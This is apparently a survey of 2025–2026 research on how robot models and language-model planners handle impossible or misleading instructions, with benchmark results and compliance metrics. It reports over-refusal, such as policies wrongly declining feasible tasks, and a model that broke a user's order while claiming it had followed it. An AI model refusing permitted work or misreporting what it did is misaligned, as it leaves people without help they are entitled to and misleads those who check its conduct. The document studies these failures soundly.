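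Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this with a benchmark called ICBench in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*. They took 30 tasks from LIBERO, a common set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and kept each scene the same but made the instruction impossible by changing the colour of the object, the colour of the destination, both colours, or a spatial relation. For example, "pick up the black bowl" became "pick up the white bowl" when there was no white bowl.

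Success still means completing the original task, so a high success rate is a bad sign here. Zhang and colleagues subtract it from the success rate with the normal instruction:

grounding score = success with the normal instruction − success with the impossible one

A model that ignores the change to the instruction scores about 0. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 97.4% of the time with normal instructions and 96.2% when the instructions named the wrong object colour, a score of 1.2.

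A robot asked for a white bowl when the only bowl is black should detect the mismatch before deciding whether to deliver the black one. The person may have misspoken and might be glad to get it, but there is no evidence in these results that the robot detected the mismatch. Putting a bottle on top of a cabinet when told to put it underneath is harder to excuse.

The remedy changes how the model distributes attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of input affects the result. Some pieces, called attention sinks, get a lot of weight whether or not they are relevant. The remedy cuts the weight of sinks in the instruction to 60% and shares the rest among the other words in proportion to their existing weights.

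Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.20, "white" has 0.02 and "bowl" has 0.06. The sink's weight drops to 0.12, which frees 0.08. "White" gets a quarter of this and rises to 0.04, and "bowl" gets the rest and rises to 0.12. The model needs no further training.

The table shows the success rate (in per cent, lower is better) on impossible instructions before and after this change, averaged over the four kinds of contradiction.

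| Model | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.2 → 79.3 | 93.5 → 89.7 | 84.8 → 42.3 |
| π0.5 | 97.0 → 96.0 | 92.8 → 90.2 | 93.0 → 90.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.7 → 87.8 | 98.4 → 85.8 | 96.2 → 64.8 |

The method worked best on the goal tasks, which share one scene, so the model needs the instruction to know what to do. Zhang and colleagues used a different version of the method for π0 to suit its design. The method helped π0.5, a newer model, very little. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also found π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 comparatively insensitive to instructions naming objects that aren't in the scene.

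Even where the method works, the robot doesn't signal that anything is wrong. On a real arm running π0, the method made the robot hover or close its gripper on nothing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the robot detected the contradiction, but a robot that failed to process the instruction might behave the same way. *ConflictVLA-Bench* is stricter, requiring a robot to show that it can do the matching valid task and to suppress the original behaviour in a coordinated way.

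### Following an unfamiliar instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested the influence of language on VLAs with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks. These reuse the LIBERO scenes but differ from the task the model practised in each scene. Because a robot could do all of them, the benchmark tests whether VLAs follow instructions, not whether they decline.

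π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9%, it completed the old task instead. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the old one in 78.6%. In one group of tasks, removing the object that the model had practised with doubled the average success rate from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object was part of the problem.

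Fang and colleagues counter this habit by comparing two predictions. One, *a*_cond, is the movement the model makes with the instruction, and the other, *a*_uncond, is the movement it makes from the image alone. The robot then carries out

*a* = *a*_uncond + ω(*a*_cond − *a*_uncond)

where ω sets how much to amplify the effect of the instruction. Suppose the image alone would send the gripper 10 cm left towards a familiar bowl, and an instruction to fetch a cup on the right reduces this to 4 cm left. The instruction has shifted the movement 6 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 9 cm and the gripper moves 1 cm left. With ω = 3, it becomes 18 cm and the gripper moves 8 cm right. Too large a value makes the movements inaccurate.

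With a separately trained model that predicts movement from the image alone, π0.5 touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts. It completed the new task in 21.7%, up only 8.5 percentage points, and the old task in 36.2%, down nearly 25 points. Much of the drop in old-task completions therefore came from attempts that now completed neither task. Average success rose more on a real robot, by 17.2 percentage points.

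This method can push the arm away from the familiar bowl, but it also has a problem with impossible instructions: if the cup in the instruction doesn't exist, the arm has no correct place to go. Even when the cup does exist, attending to it may not be enough. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes VLAs that attended to an object in its new place but moved the arm to where the object had been in training.

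### Searching before reporting "not found"

A robot looking at a table can sometimes tell at once that an object is missing, but a robot sent to another room can't, because the object may be behind a door or around a corner. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in simulated buildings made from scans of real ones. The agent follows an instruction to the right room, searches it, and answers FOUND or NOT-FOUND.

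The need is realistic because people often forget where things are. Su and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recalled an object's location incorrectly about one time in seven.

They built the infeasible instructions from REVERIE, an existing set of instructions about objects in these buildings:

1. A language model receives an instruction and a list of the objects in the target room. It replaces the target with a plausible object that isn't on the list and adjusts the verb. In one laundry room, "turn off the exhaust fan" became "sit on the stool".
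2. An image detector searches every view of the room for the new object. If it finds one, the program rules that object out and the language model tries again.

Each infeasible instruction is paired with a feasible one that has the same starting point and room, so an agent can't tell the two apart by where they lead. People checked 5% of the pairs and found errors in fewer than 2%. The main test uses 718 pairs in buildings that the agents did not see in training.

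### Why adding a NOT-FOUND action was not enough

The simplest solution is to add NOT-FOUND to the agent's list of actions and train it to imitate examples of good searches. Su and colleagues did this with DUET, an established navigation model, but it tended to give up before it had searched enough, which they call premature abstention.

One explanation for the agent's unreliable decisions to stop is the way it learns to search. The example route it learns from is only one of several good routes through a room, and nothing in it marks when the search is complete. Once the agent strays from the example, it sees views unlike those in its training, and its mistakes build up. Its decision to stop is then especially unreliable.

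Their alternative, ROAM, first moves the agent with a version of DUET trained only to reach the right room. A language model then directs the search, using descriptions of each view and estimates of how far the agent could walk in each direction. The agent answers FOUND if an object detector detects the target with enough confidence. It may answer NOT-FOUND only once it has searched enough, run out of places to look, or reached a fixed limit.

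Su and colleagues score each attempt with a measure called REV-SPL. An attempt scores 0 if the agent misses the room or gives the wrong answer. Otherwise, its score is

*C* × min(*p*/ℓ, ℓ/*p*)

where *C* is the share of the room's objects that came into view, *p* is the length of the search and ℓ is the length of a reference search. An agent that answers correctly after seeing 60% of the objects on a search half as long as the reference scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Searching for too long also lowers the score.

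The table gives the results in per cent. "Room and answer" is the share of attempts in which the agent both reached the room and answered correctly.

| Agent | Reached room | Room and answer | Objects seen | REV-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET with NOT-FOUND | 53.8 | 33.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| NavGPT | 8.2 | 5.4 | 59.1 | 1.0 |
| MapGPT | 30.0 | 14.0 | 63.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4 | 22.0 | 80.9 | 1.5 |
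| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 6.1 |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6 | 41.4 | 82.8 | 5.6 |

ROAM was better than DUET at reaching the room and searching it, but its more thorough search seems to have prevented few wrong answers about whether an instruction was feasible. Among attempts that reached the room, DUET answered correctly in about 63%, and the two versions of ROAM in 64% and 66%. Since half of the instructions were feasible, an agent that always gave the same answer would have been right about half the time.

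The REV-SPL scores are very low partly because they depend heavily on the reference length, which the agent never sees. ROAM gave more correct answers with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, but scored lower because it searched more than twice as far. The longer search may be worth it for a robot that is about to tell someone their medicine isn't in the bathroom. All of these language models are old, and a current one might search and decide much better.

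### When stopping is dangerous

A robot may also discover that a task is impossible after it has started. Declining then means stopping partway, perhaps while holding something fragile. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such stops in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, for tasks that a designer has prohibited. Those tasks are feasible, but a robot that gives up on an infeasible task also has to stop safely.

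Researchers let an ordinary policy begin a prohibited task and then handed control to a policy trained not to do it. Some of the trained policies never turned on a stove when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on every time they took over midway. Others left a task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

Liu and colleagues therefore teach the robot to keep its arm still and leave its gripper as it is instead of performing the prohibited task. They relabel every moment in demonstrations of that task with this command, then train the policy on these examples and on ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a takeover, this policy completed the prohibited task in 1.3% of episodes, compared with 99.7% for the original policy, and the researchers recorded no drops or other physical incidents.

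This works only where holding still is safe. Before training, Liu and colleagues tested tasks for this with a scripted hold and left out those that failed. A robot holding soap in its gripper would probably pass, but one that freezes while tilting a kettle will keep pouring.

### Refusing tasks the robot could do

The main objection to training models to decline is that they may also refuse feasible tasks. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues trained a policy only on the examples of holding still, without the ordinary demonstrations, and its success on permitted tasks fell to zero.

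The table shows the success rate in per cent on feasible tasks before and after each change.

| Method | Feasible tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVA | Nine simulated tasks | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Attention change, π0 | LIBERO | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Attention change, π0.5 | LIBERO | 97.8 | 96.3 |
| Attention change, OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO | 98.0 | 98.5 |
| Holding still | LIBERO, spatial | 99.2 | 96.9 |
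| Holding still | LIBERO, object | 94.2 | 93.1 |
| ROAM | REVERIE | Not measured | 45.2 |

Most of these changes are small, which is good evidence against widespread refusal. Fang and colleagues also report that amplifying the instruction preserved a real robot's performance on familiar tasks. The result for π0.5 is less reassuring, because on the object tasks the attention change lowered success with valid instructions by 4.0 percentage points, more than it lowered success with impossible ones.

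Success rates also don't distinguish refusals from other failures. IVA succeeded less often than LLARVA on three of the nine tasks, by two or three episodes out of 25 on each. Hsieh and colleagues don't report how many of IVA's failures were refusals rather than clumsy movements. IVA slid a block to its target in 92% of valid episodes, so it can have wrongly declined at most 8% of them. It never closed a jar when the instruction was valid, so on that task it could have wrongly declined any share of the valid episodes.

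Su and colleagues come closer to measuring the problem by tracing the causes of ROAM's false NOT-FOUND answers on feasible instructions. They attributed 55.7% to not reaching the right room, 31.0% to trouble recognising the object and 13.3% to poor searching, but they don't say how often these false answers occurred. The REVERIE result doesn't include a score for the same agent without a NOT-FOUND option, so it can't show how much adding that option lowered performance.

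Even a low rate of false refusals could be a nuisance in a home, because most requests there are probably feasible. Suppose one instruction in 100 is impossible and the model always catches it, but it also declines 5% of the other 99. It will refuse about six instructions, five of them by mistake. The studies can't show this because they use a far higher share of impossible instructions than people would give at home. Half of the instructions in VLN-NF are infeasible, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the mix in their data is artificial.

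A wrong refusal does less harm if the model explains it, because the person can then correct the mistake. If the robot just hovers over the soap, the person has to work out whether it has declined, failed or broken down.

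## What compliance and cooperation rates show

People who favour different ways of handling bad advice disagree partly because they count different things. Kambhampati and colleagues count the plans that pass a validator, Ren and colleagues count correct plans and questions, and Hsieh and colleagues count the false premises that a model detects. A compliance rate, which some researchers call a cooperation or acceptance rate, is the share of recommendations that an agent follows. A careful agent and a careless one can have the same rate, so it isn't enough on its own as a common measure.

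### Two agents that comply equally often

Suppose an adviser gives two agents the same 100 recommendations, 80 sound and 20 infeasible. An agent "follows" an infeasible recommendation if it tries to carry it out.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice followed | 70 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Infeasible advice followed | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Compliance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate | 50% | 0% |
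| Right-advice rejection rate | 12.5% | 0% |

Both agents comply 80% of the time, but agent A accepts half of the wrong advice and agent B accepts none. Agent A also rejects 10 of the 80 sound recommendations.

To see how much the compliance rate can hide, let *s* be the share of advice that is sound, *r* the right-advice rejection rate and *w* the wrong-advice acceptance rate. Then

compliance = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*w*

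For agent A, this is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. Knowing only the compliance rate and *s* leaves one equation with two unknowns, *r* and *w*. When the compliance rate and *s* are both 0.8, the equation reduces to *w* = 4*r*. An agent that follows 80% of advice at random has *r* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.8. The worst case is an agent that follows all 20 infeasible recommendations and rejects 20 sound ones, with *r* = 0.25 and *w* = 1. A compliance rate of 80% is therefore compatible with any wrong-advice acceptance rate from 0 to 100%.

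The compliance rate also depends on how much of the advice is sound. Agent A complies about 86% of the time when 95% of the advice is sound, but only about 69% of the time when half of it is, even with the same two error rates. A designer might mistake this drop, which comes from worse advice, for the agent becoming more likely to reject sound advice.

The compliance rate also depends on when the agent asks for advice. An agent that chooses when to ask, like the one in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, will have a high compliance rate if it asks only when it predicts that it will follow the answer, even if it isn't especially likely to accept advice in general.

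Tests with only one kind of instruction can measure only one kind of error. Yeke and colleagues report an abstention rate only for instructions that a planner should not carry out, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Most robot benchmarks include only valid instructions, so a robot loses no points for obeying without checking.

### Deciding whether an agent followed the advice

To measure either error rate, researchers must be able to tell when an agent has followed a recommendation. The simplest test is whether its action matches the recommended one. This works in a grid world, where the adviser names one of a few moves, but the agent might have made the same move anyway. Suppose the agent's moves match the advice 80% of the time and would have matched 70% of the time without it. The compliance rate is 80%, but the advice raised the share of matching moves by only 10 percentage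 points.

Finding that baseline means running the agent without the advice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, did this with software agents, not robots. They took existing benchmarks, added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task, and compared scores:

relative change = (score with the suggestion − score without it) / score without it

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, bad advice lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 67.4 to 36.0, a relative drop of about 47%. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 67.9 to 61.7, a relative drop of about 9%. Wu and colleagues also calculate the drop only on tasks that an agent solved without the suggestion, to separate the effect of bad advice from a lack of ability. That separation is imperfect because an agent that solved a task partly by luck may fail the next time even without bad advice.

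A drop in score measures the harm that advice does, not how often the agent follows it, because an agent can start on a wrong suggestion, discover the problem and recover. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored slightly higher with the misleading suggestions than without them (63.0 against 61.5), but the scores don't show how many of the suggestions it tried.

Programming assistants offer a more direct record of compliance, because a programmer explicitly accepts or rejects each suggestion. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), an assistant that made short suggestions had a high acceptance rate with simulated programmers but did not produce correct programs more often. The researchers suspect that short suggestions are easier to accept. If so, a robot's adviser could raise its compliance rate just by splitting the same plan into smaller steps.

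### Coding how agents use advice

Advice in ordinary language rarely corresponds to a single action, so someone has to read the record and judge how far the agent followed it. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model called Caddie to advise other language models partway through a task, rewarding it when the advised agent succeeded. They classified the advice as followed, partly followed, ignored or unobservable. The agents followed most of it, fully or in part.

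The compliance rate can change a great deal depending on how researchers count partial compliance and unobservable cases. Suppose an agent follows 50 of 100 pieces of advice, partly follows 20 and ignores 10, and the record doesn't show what it did with the other 20. The rate is 50% if only full compliance counts and the unobservable cases stay in the total. It is 70 / 80 = 87.5% if partial compliance counts and the unobservable cases are excluded.

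The four categories also don't distinguish good advice from bad. In one customer-service task, an adviser without Caddie's training told the agent to refund a damaged bicycle to a Visa card, although the order's payment history listed a Mastercard. The agent used the Visa card, the system rejected the return, and the case went to a human. A coder would mark this advice as followed, so the coding needs a second label for whether the advice was good.

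The agents did better on tasks where they received Caddie's advice than on the same tasks without an adviser. Because the agents chose when to ask, Polezhaev and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the advice caused the improvement. The researchers also tested Caddie in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text, where it raised success from about 24% to 50%. But the four-way coding covers only web-search and customer-service agents, which have no body.

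### Orders that go against the agent's interest

Another approach is to give the agent an order that it would have no reason to carry out on its own. Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026), in *The Pushback Paradox*, had language models play a 15-round game for imaginary marshmallows. In each round, the model replies "take" or "wait". The game has two versions, which the researchers call probes:

- In the active probe, taking pays one marshmallow and waiting until the end pays two. The user orders the model to take.
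- In the passive probe, taking pays one marshmallow for each remaining round, including the current one, and waiting until the end pays three. The user orders the model to wait.

In round *t* of the passive probe, taking yields 16 − *t* marshmallows. The reward is 15 in the first round and still four in round 12, so a model that waits that long has given up a larger reward to follow the order.

Each of 12 models played each version 20 times. If *c*_A is the share of active games in which the model took as ordered, and *c*_P the share of passive games in which it waited as ordered, the overall compliance index is

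κ = ½(*c*_A + *c*_P)

Seven models mostly followed both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the order to take and always followed the order to wait, so the average of their two rates, κ, is 0.5. A model that always took and never waited would also score 0.5. The difference could be serious in a robot, because only the first kind of model would obey an order to hold back. Bühler and colleagues therefore report both rates as well as the average.

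Low compliance didn't always mean refusal. Qwen3-30B-A3B waited in every round, as instructed, in only seven of its 20 passive games. In the other 13, it waited for 14 rounds and then took in the last one, apparently because it treated the game as over. Its explanation was that it had followed the instruction. Counting those games as compliance raises *c*_P from 35% to 100%.

Compliance rates also depend on when compliance is measured. GPT-5-mini broke the order to wait in 19 games, but in four of them it first waited for one to five rounds, explaining that it was following the instruction. Measuring only the first round would have counted those four games as compliant.

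These models had no body or tools and could only choose between two words. The orders were also feasible, so the game measures how far a model defers to a user when obeying has a downside, not whether it notices that an order is impossible.

### Pairing each impossible task with a possible one

A VLA that outputs only movements can't announce a refusal, so researchers have to infer one from what the robot does. Hou, Wu and Chang built *ConflictVLA-Bench* to make that inference more reliable. They started with 40 valid tasks from LIBERO and changed the instructions so that no robot could satisfy them, while leaving the scenes alone. The conflicts fall into four families:

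- The instruction contradicts itself.
- The instruction names an object or container that the scene lacks.
- The instruction assumes a false spatial relation, such as an object being next to something it isn't next to.
- Everything in the instruction exists, but the action is physically impossible.

A conflict can involve one or more steps and one or more faults. The researchers inspected every case by hand and kept 1,413. Each appears once with the normal prompt and once with a prompt to check the instruction first, making 2,826 test cases. They ran eight VLAs on each test case from five starting states, for 14,130 attempts per model.

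Each of these attempts is paired with another in which the same model starts from the same state with the same kind of prompt but receives the valid instruction. The valid-instruction attempt shows whether the robot can do the original task and how it normally moves. Three measures compare the two attempts.

Target approach is how much closer the gripper gets to the original object in the conflict attempt, divided by how much closer it gets in the valid attempt. If the gripper gets 38 cm closer to a bowl in the valid attempt and 28 cm closer in the conflict attempt, the score is 28 / 38, or about 74%. Scores above 100% count as 100%.

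Trajectory similarity depends on *d*, the average gap between the two paths after a program has aligned them to allow for differences in speed:

similarity = exp(−*d* / 10 cm)

An average gap of 5 cm gives about 61%, and one of 10 cm gives about 37%. The researchers calculate the percentage for the whole attempt and separately for the first 20 actions.

Reduced movement is the percentage by which the robot's average movement is lower in the conflict attempt than in the valid one. A robot that stays still in the conflict attempt scores 100%, and one that moves equally in both attempts scores 0%.

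The table gives the results in per cent with the normal prompt.

| Model | Valid task completed | Original task completed despite conflict | Target approach | Similarity, first 20 actions | Reduced movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 6.7 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 8.0 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 10.2 |
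| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 6.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 10.1 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 13.2 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 9.5 |

π0.5 still completed the original task in 77.2% of conflict attempts. When the instruction contradicted itself, it did so in 93.8%, barely less than the 95.0% it managed with the matching valid instructions. When the action was physically impossible, it did so in 59.0%.

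These figures don't measure how often robots accept wrong advice. A robot that receives an impossible instruction and completes the original task without comment has neither followed the instruction nor refused it, much like the planner that turned on the shower. The person might sometimes be happy with the result, but a count of followed and rejected advice would leave this case out.

### Why failure is not refusal

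OpenVLA completed the original task in only 22.5% of conflict attempts, the lowest rate of the eight models, but this is weak evidence of caution. Its gripper still covered 76.5% of the usual distance towards the target, and its movement fell by only 27.6%. In many of these attempts, the arm apparently set off for the familiar object and then failed to complete the task.

Hou, Wu and Chang looked separately at conflict attempts that failed even though the valid partner succeeded, to rule out tasks that a model can't do anyway. In these, OpenVLA's average target approach was 68.7%, and its movement fell by 37.0%. For π0-FAST, the figures were 74.1% and 17.8%. The researchers call this pattern "failed persistence", meaning that the robot keeps behaving as though it were trying to complete the original task but doesn't complete it.

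Not every failure fits this description, because the scores varied widely from one attempt to the next. The measures of approach and similarity are also somewhat generous, because both attempts start from the same position and their paths can't diverge far in the first 20 actions. A robot reaching for a different object on a small table may also get closer to the original one. It would help to know how the same robot scores when it correctly does another task in the same scene. The score for reduced movement is less open to this objection, and it was low for most models.

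Completion is an especially poor test of whether a robot followed infeasible advice, because no robot can complete an infeasible action. If researchers counted only completed actions, every agent would have a wrong-advice acceptance rate of zero, even one that attempted every infeasible action suggested to it. They should count attempts instead, because an agent that attempts the action has followed the advice. A failed attempt can also do damage, since an arm that reaches for an object and misses may knock over whatever is beside it.

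The prompt that told models to check the instruction reduced completions under conflict, but it reduced success on valid tasks by about the same proportion. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task in 24.0% of conflict attempts, down from 44.8%, and its success on valid tasks fell from 83.4% to 44.6%. Both rates fell by about 46% of their original value. OpenVLA's completions under conflict fell by 5.4 percentage points and its success on valid tasks by 20.2 points, or about a quarter in each case. A prompt that made the models worse at everything would have had the same effect, so researchers also need the valid tasks to tell whether a prompt helps models handle conflict.

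The other six models showed smaller or mixed changes. No model improved on all four measures (target approach, the two similarity measures and reduced movement). These VLAs learned from short task descriptions, so a paragraph about checking premises may confuse them more than it helps.

### When obedience doesn't depend on the instruction

A high success rate on valid tasks isn't good evidence of compliance, because a robot may complete the right task without using the instruction. This can happen on the LIBERO benchmark, where the test tasks repeat the training tasks with only small changes in the objects' starting positions.

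*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot instructed to pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When the researchers replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the robot still picked up the dressing and went on much as before. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often each mistake occurs.

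Zhou and colleagues also published scores for LIBERO tasks with changed instructions, but their evaluation code had a fault. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code gave the robot the original instruction and then scored it on the changed task, so a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The maintainers of LIBERO-PRO have acknowledged the fault. The fault can't explain the demonstrations with the missing or replaced dressing, because those used the original instruction.

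With the fault corrected, π0.5 still completed only 11.0% to 53.0% of the changed tasks, depending on the group, compared with more than 90% of the originals. To check that the changed tasks were possible, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that used the instruction and the exact positions of the objects. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts in the group where π0.5 scored 11.0%.

Two other experiments measure how often a model can succeed with little or no help from language. On the 24 simulated tasks in *LangForce*, a model's success rate was 47.8% with instructions and 44.6% from images alone, so a compliance rate based on these tasks would mostly measure how well the robot guesses the task from the scene. *LangForce* also makes this comparison on LIBERO. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) replaced LIBERO's instructions with random sentences and counted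 how often π0.5 still completed the original task. The table gives both sets of results in per cent.

| LIBERO tasks | *LangForce*: images and instructions | *LangForce*: images alone | π0.5: normal instruction | π0.5: random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 98.8 | 66.4 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 64.9 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 78.6 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 98.0 | 11.7 |

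The scene usually identifies the task, except in the goal group, where all ten tasks share one scene. Without instructions, the image-only model succeeded on those tasks about as often as it would by picking one of the ten at random.

*LangForce* expresses this limit in terms of information. If ℓ is the instruction, *a* the robot's action and *v* the scene, then

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

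*H*(ℓ | *v*) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. *I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) is how much the action reveals about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals. If each scene has only one task, *H*(ℓ | *v*) is zero, so the action can't reveal anything more about the instruction, and even a perfect success rate can't show that the robot used the instruction. If ten tasks are equally likely in the same scene, *H*(ℓ | *v*) is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and the robot has to get that information from the instruction.

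Jiang and colleagues also asked for a visible, reachable object other than the one the robot had learned to pick up in that scene. In simulation, π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of attempts and for the familiar one in 86.5%. On a real robot, the figures were 10.8% and 80.8%. GR00T N1.7 went for the requested object even less often. These requests were feasible, so the robots failed to follow sound instructions. Yet when the instruction named the familiar object, π0.5 had a 98.2% success rate on the same group of simulated tasks.

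Changing an instruction can change what a VLA does, even when the robot doesn't do what was asked. Chen and colleagues watched and labelled 381 attempts by π0.5 at tasks with a changed instruction or scene. The robot did the original task, or something close to it, in 52% of attempts, another task from its training in 15%, and what the change required, at least roughly, in 27%. In one set of 30 attempts, with several parts of the instruction changed at once, it did another task from its training in 21 and the requested task in none. A robot that ignored language would have kept doing the original task, so the instruction did have an effect, though not the intended one.

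A test that checks only whether the robot's behaviour changes with the instruction would overestimate compliance, because the robot can change to the wrong behaviour. Judging whether the new behaviour is right takes some care. A second person independently labelled 117 of the attempts. The two labellers agreed on 91% when they only had to separate familiar behaviour from correct behaviour, but on 74% when they used all seven detailed labels.

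Completing a task also doesn't show that a robot followed advice about how to do it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) found that telling VLAs how to act while they worked generally failed to raise their success rates and often made them perform substantially worse. An adviser that suggests single movements gives this kind of advice, so success with whole-task instructions is weak evidence that a VLA could use it.

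### What a report of compliance needs

An adequate report of compliance contains:

- the numbers of sound and unsound recommendations, how the researchers told them apart, and separate rates for accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice
- the rule for deciding whether the agent followed a recommendation, with the numbers of partly followed and unobservable cases
- what the same agent does in the same situations without the advice
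- what the agent did when it didn't follow the advice, including whether it stopped, asked, did something else, or tried and failed
- success on matching valid tasks with the same prompt
- who decided when the agent received advice

An evaluation also needs enough infeasible recommendations. Agent B followed none of 20, but an agent that follows 14% of them on average would still follow none in about one of every 20 such tests. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, an agent has to reject all of about 300 infeasible recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 is infeasible, that takes about 30,000 recommendations, so researchers will usually have to add infeasible ones on purpose.

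Such a test contains far more bad advice than an agent would get in a home, so the report should also apply the two error rates to a realistic mix of good and bad advice. It should also describe what could have happened each time the agent accepted bad advice, because tugging at a locked drawer and putting a metal bowl in a microwave count the same in an error rate.

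## Whether models recognise infeasible and invented plans

A designer can rely on a model to decline bad plans only if the model can tell them from good ones. If it can, training or prompting may be enough; otherwise the robot needs a check outside the model. The evidence is hard to interpret because how often a model declines bad plans can depend on its prompt. In one test from May 2026, GPT 5.4 Mini abstained on 15% of the bad instructions with an ordinary prompt and on 89% with a cautionary one.

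### HEAL: making the task and the scene disagree

HEAL (Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2025) builds on the household tasks in *Embodied Agent Interface*, where a language model receives a task in words and a list of the objects in the scene and their states. The model writes goals, which are either states ("the washing machine is on") or relations ("the soap is inside the washing machine"). Other software turns the goals into actions, so any object the model invents at this stage ends up in the robot's plan.

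The researchers made 2,574 cases in two simulated environments, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, by changing the task or the scene in one of four ways:

- Distractor: they add an object to the task that the scene lacks and the task doesn't need, like the printer that the robot was told not to bump into.
- Removed object: they delete something the task needs from the list of objects.
- Synonym: they rename objects in the list, so the "washing machine" becomes a "washer".
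- Contradiction: they replace the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene, so nothing the task needs is there.

The right answer is the original set of goals for a distractor or a synonym, and a refusal or an empty set for a removed object or a contradiction.

HEAL measures invented objects in two ways, both borrowed from research on image captions. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that don't exist:

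*C* = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

POPE starts from a list of objects known to be absent and checks whether the output mentions each one:

*P* = absent objects mentioned / absent objects checked

Suppose the scene has a table, a plate and a cupboard, but the task needs soap and a washing machine. A model writes goals that mention all three objects in the scene and the washing machine. One of the four objects mentioned is invented, so *C* is 25%. One of the two absent objects appears, so *P* is 50%. Mentioning more real objects would lower *C* but leave *P* unchanged.

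The table gives VirtualHome results in per cent. The last column covers only outputs without invented objects and shows the share that were empty or were refusals.

| Model | *C*, original tasks | *C*, contradiction | *P*, contradiction | Empty or refused, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 14.4 | 40.1 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 36.0 | 61.9 | 43.3 |
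| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 36.8 | 60.9 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 37.6 | 60.1 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 19.7 | 57.1 | 63.4 | Not reported |

These rows include the best and worst of the 12 models on the contradiction cases, as measured by *C*. All the models are now old, so the rates don't describe current planners. The differences between kinds of case may have lasted longer than the rates.

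The two measures can differ widely. On contradictions in BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o scored 31.9% by *C* but 9.9% by *P*. A model would get such scores if it usually returned no goals but invented objects when it did return some, because an empty answer adds nothing to *C* but counts in the model's favour under *P*. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented no objects in those cases. BEHAVIOR's task descriptions are close to the goals, so a model has fewer gaps to fill.

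The synonym cases are weak evidence about recognition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.0% on them in VirtualHome, twice its rate on contradictions, but a model that writes "washing machine" for a "washer" has only used the wrong name. A program that matches names exactly would still reject the goal, but it could correct the name using a list of synonyms.

### Noticing the problem and planning anyway

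When no valid plan existed, letting Gemini 2.5 Flash think before it answered raised its rate of invented objects in VirtualHome, from 18.4% to 36.0% on contradictions and from 14.4% to 22.4% when a needed object was missing. When a valid plan did exist, thinking lowered the rate, from 2.1% to 0.6% with distractors and from 12.7% to 5.7% with synonyms.

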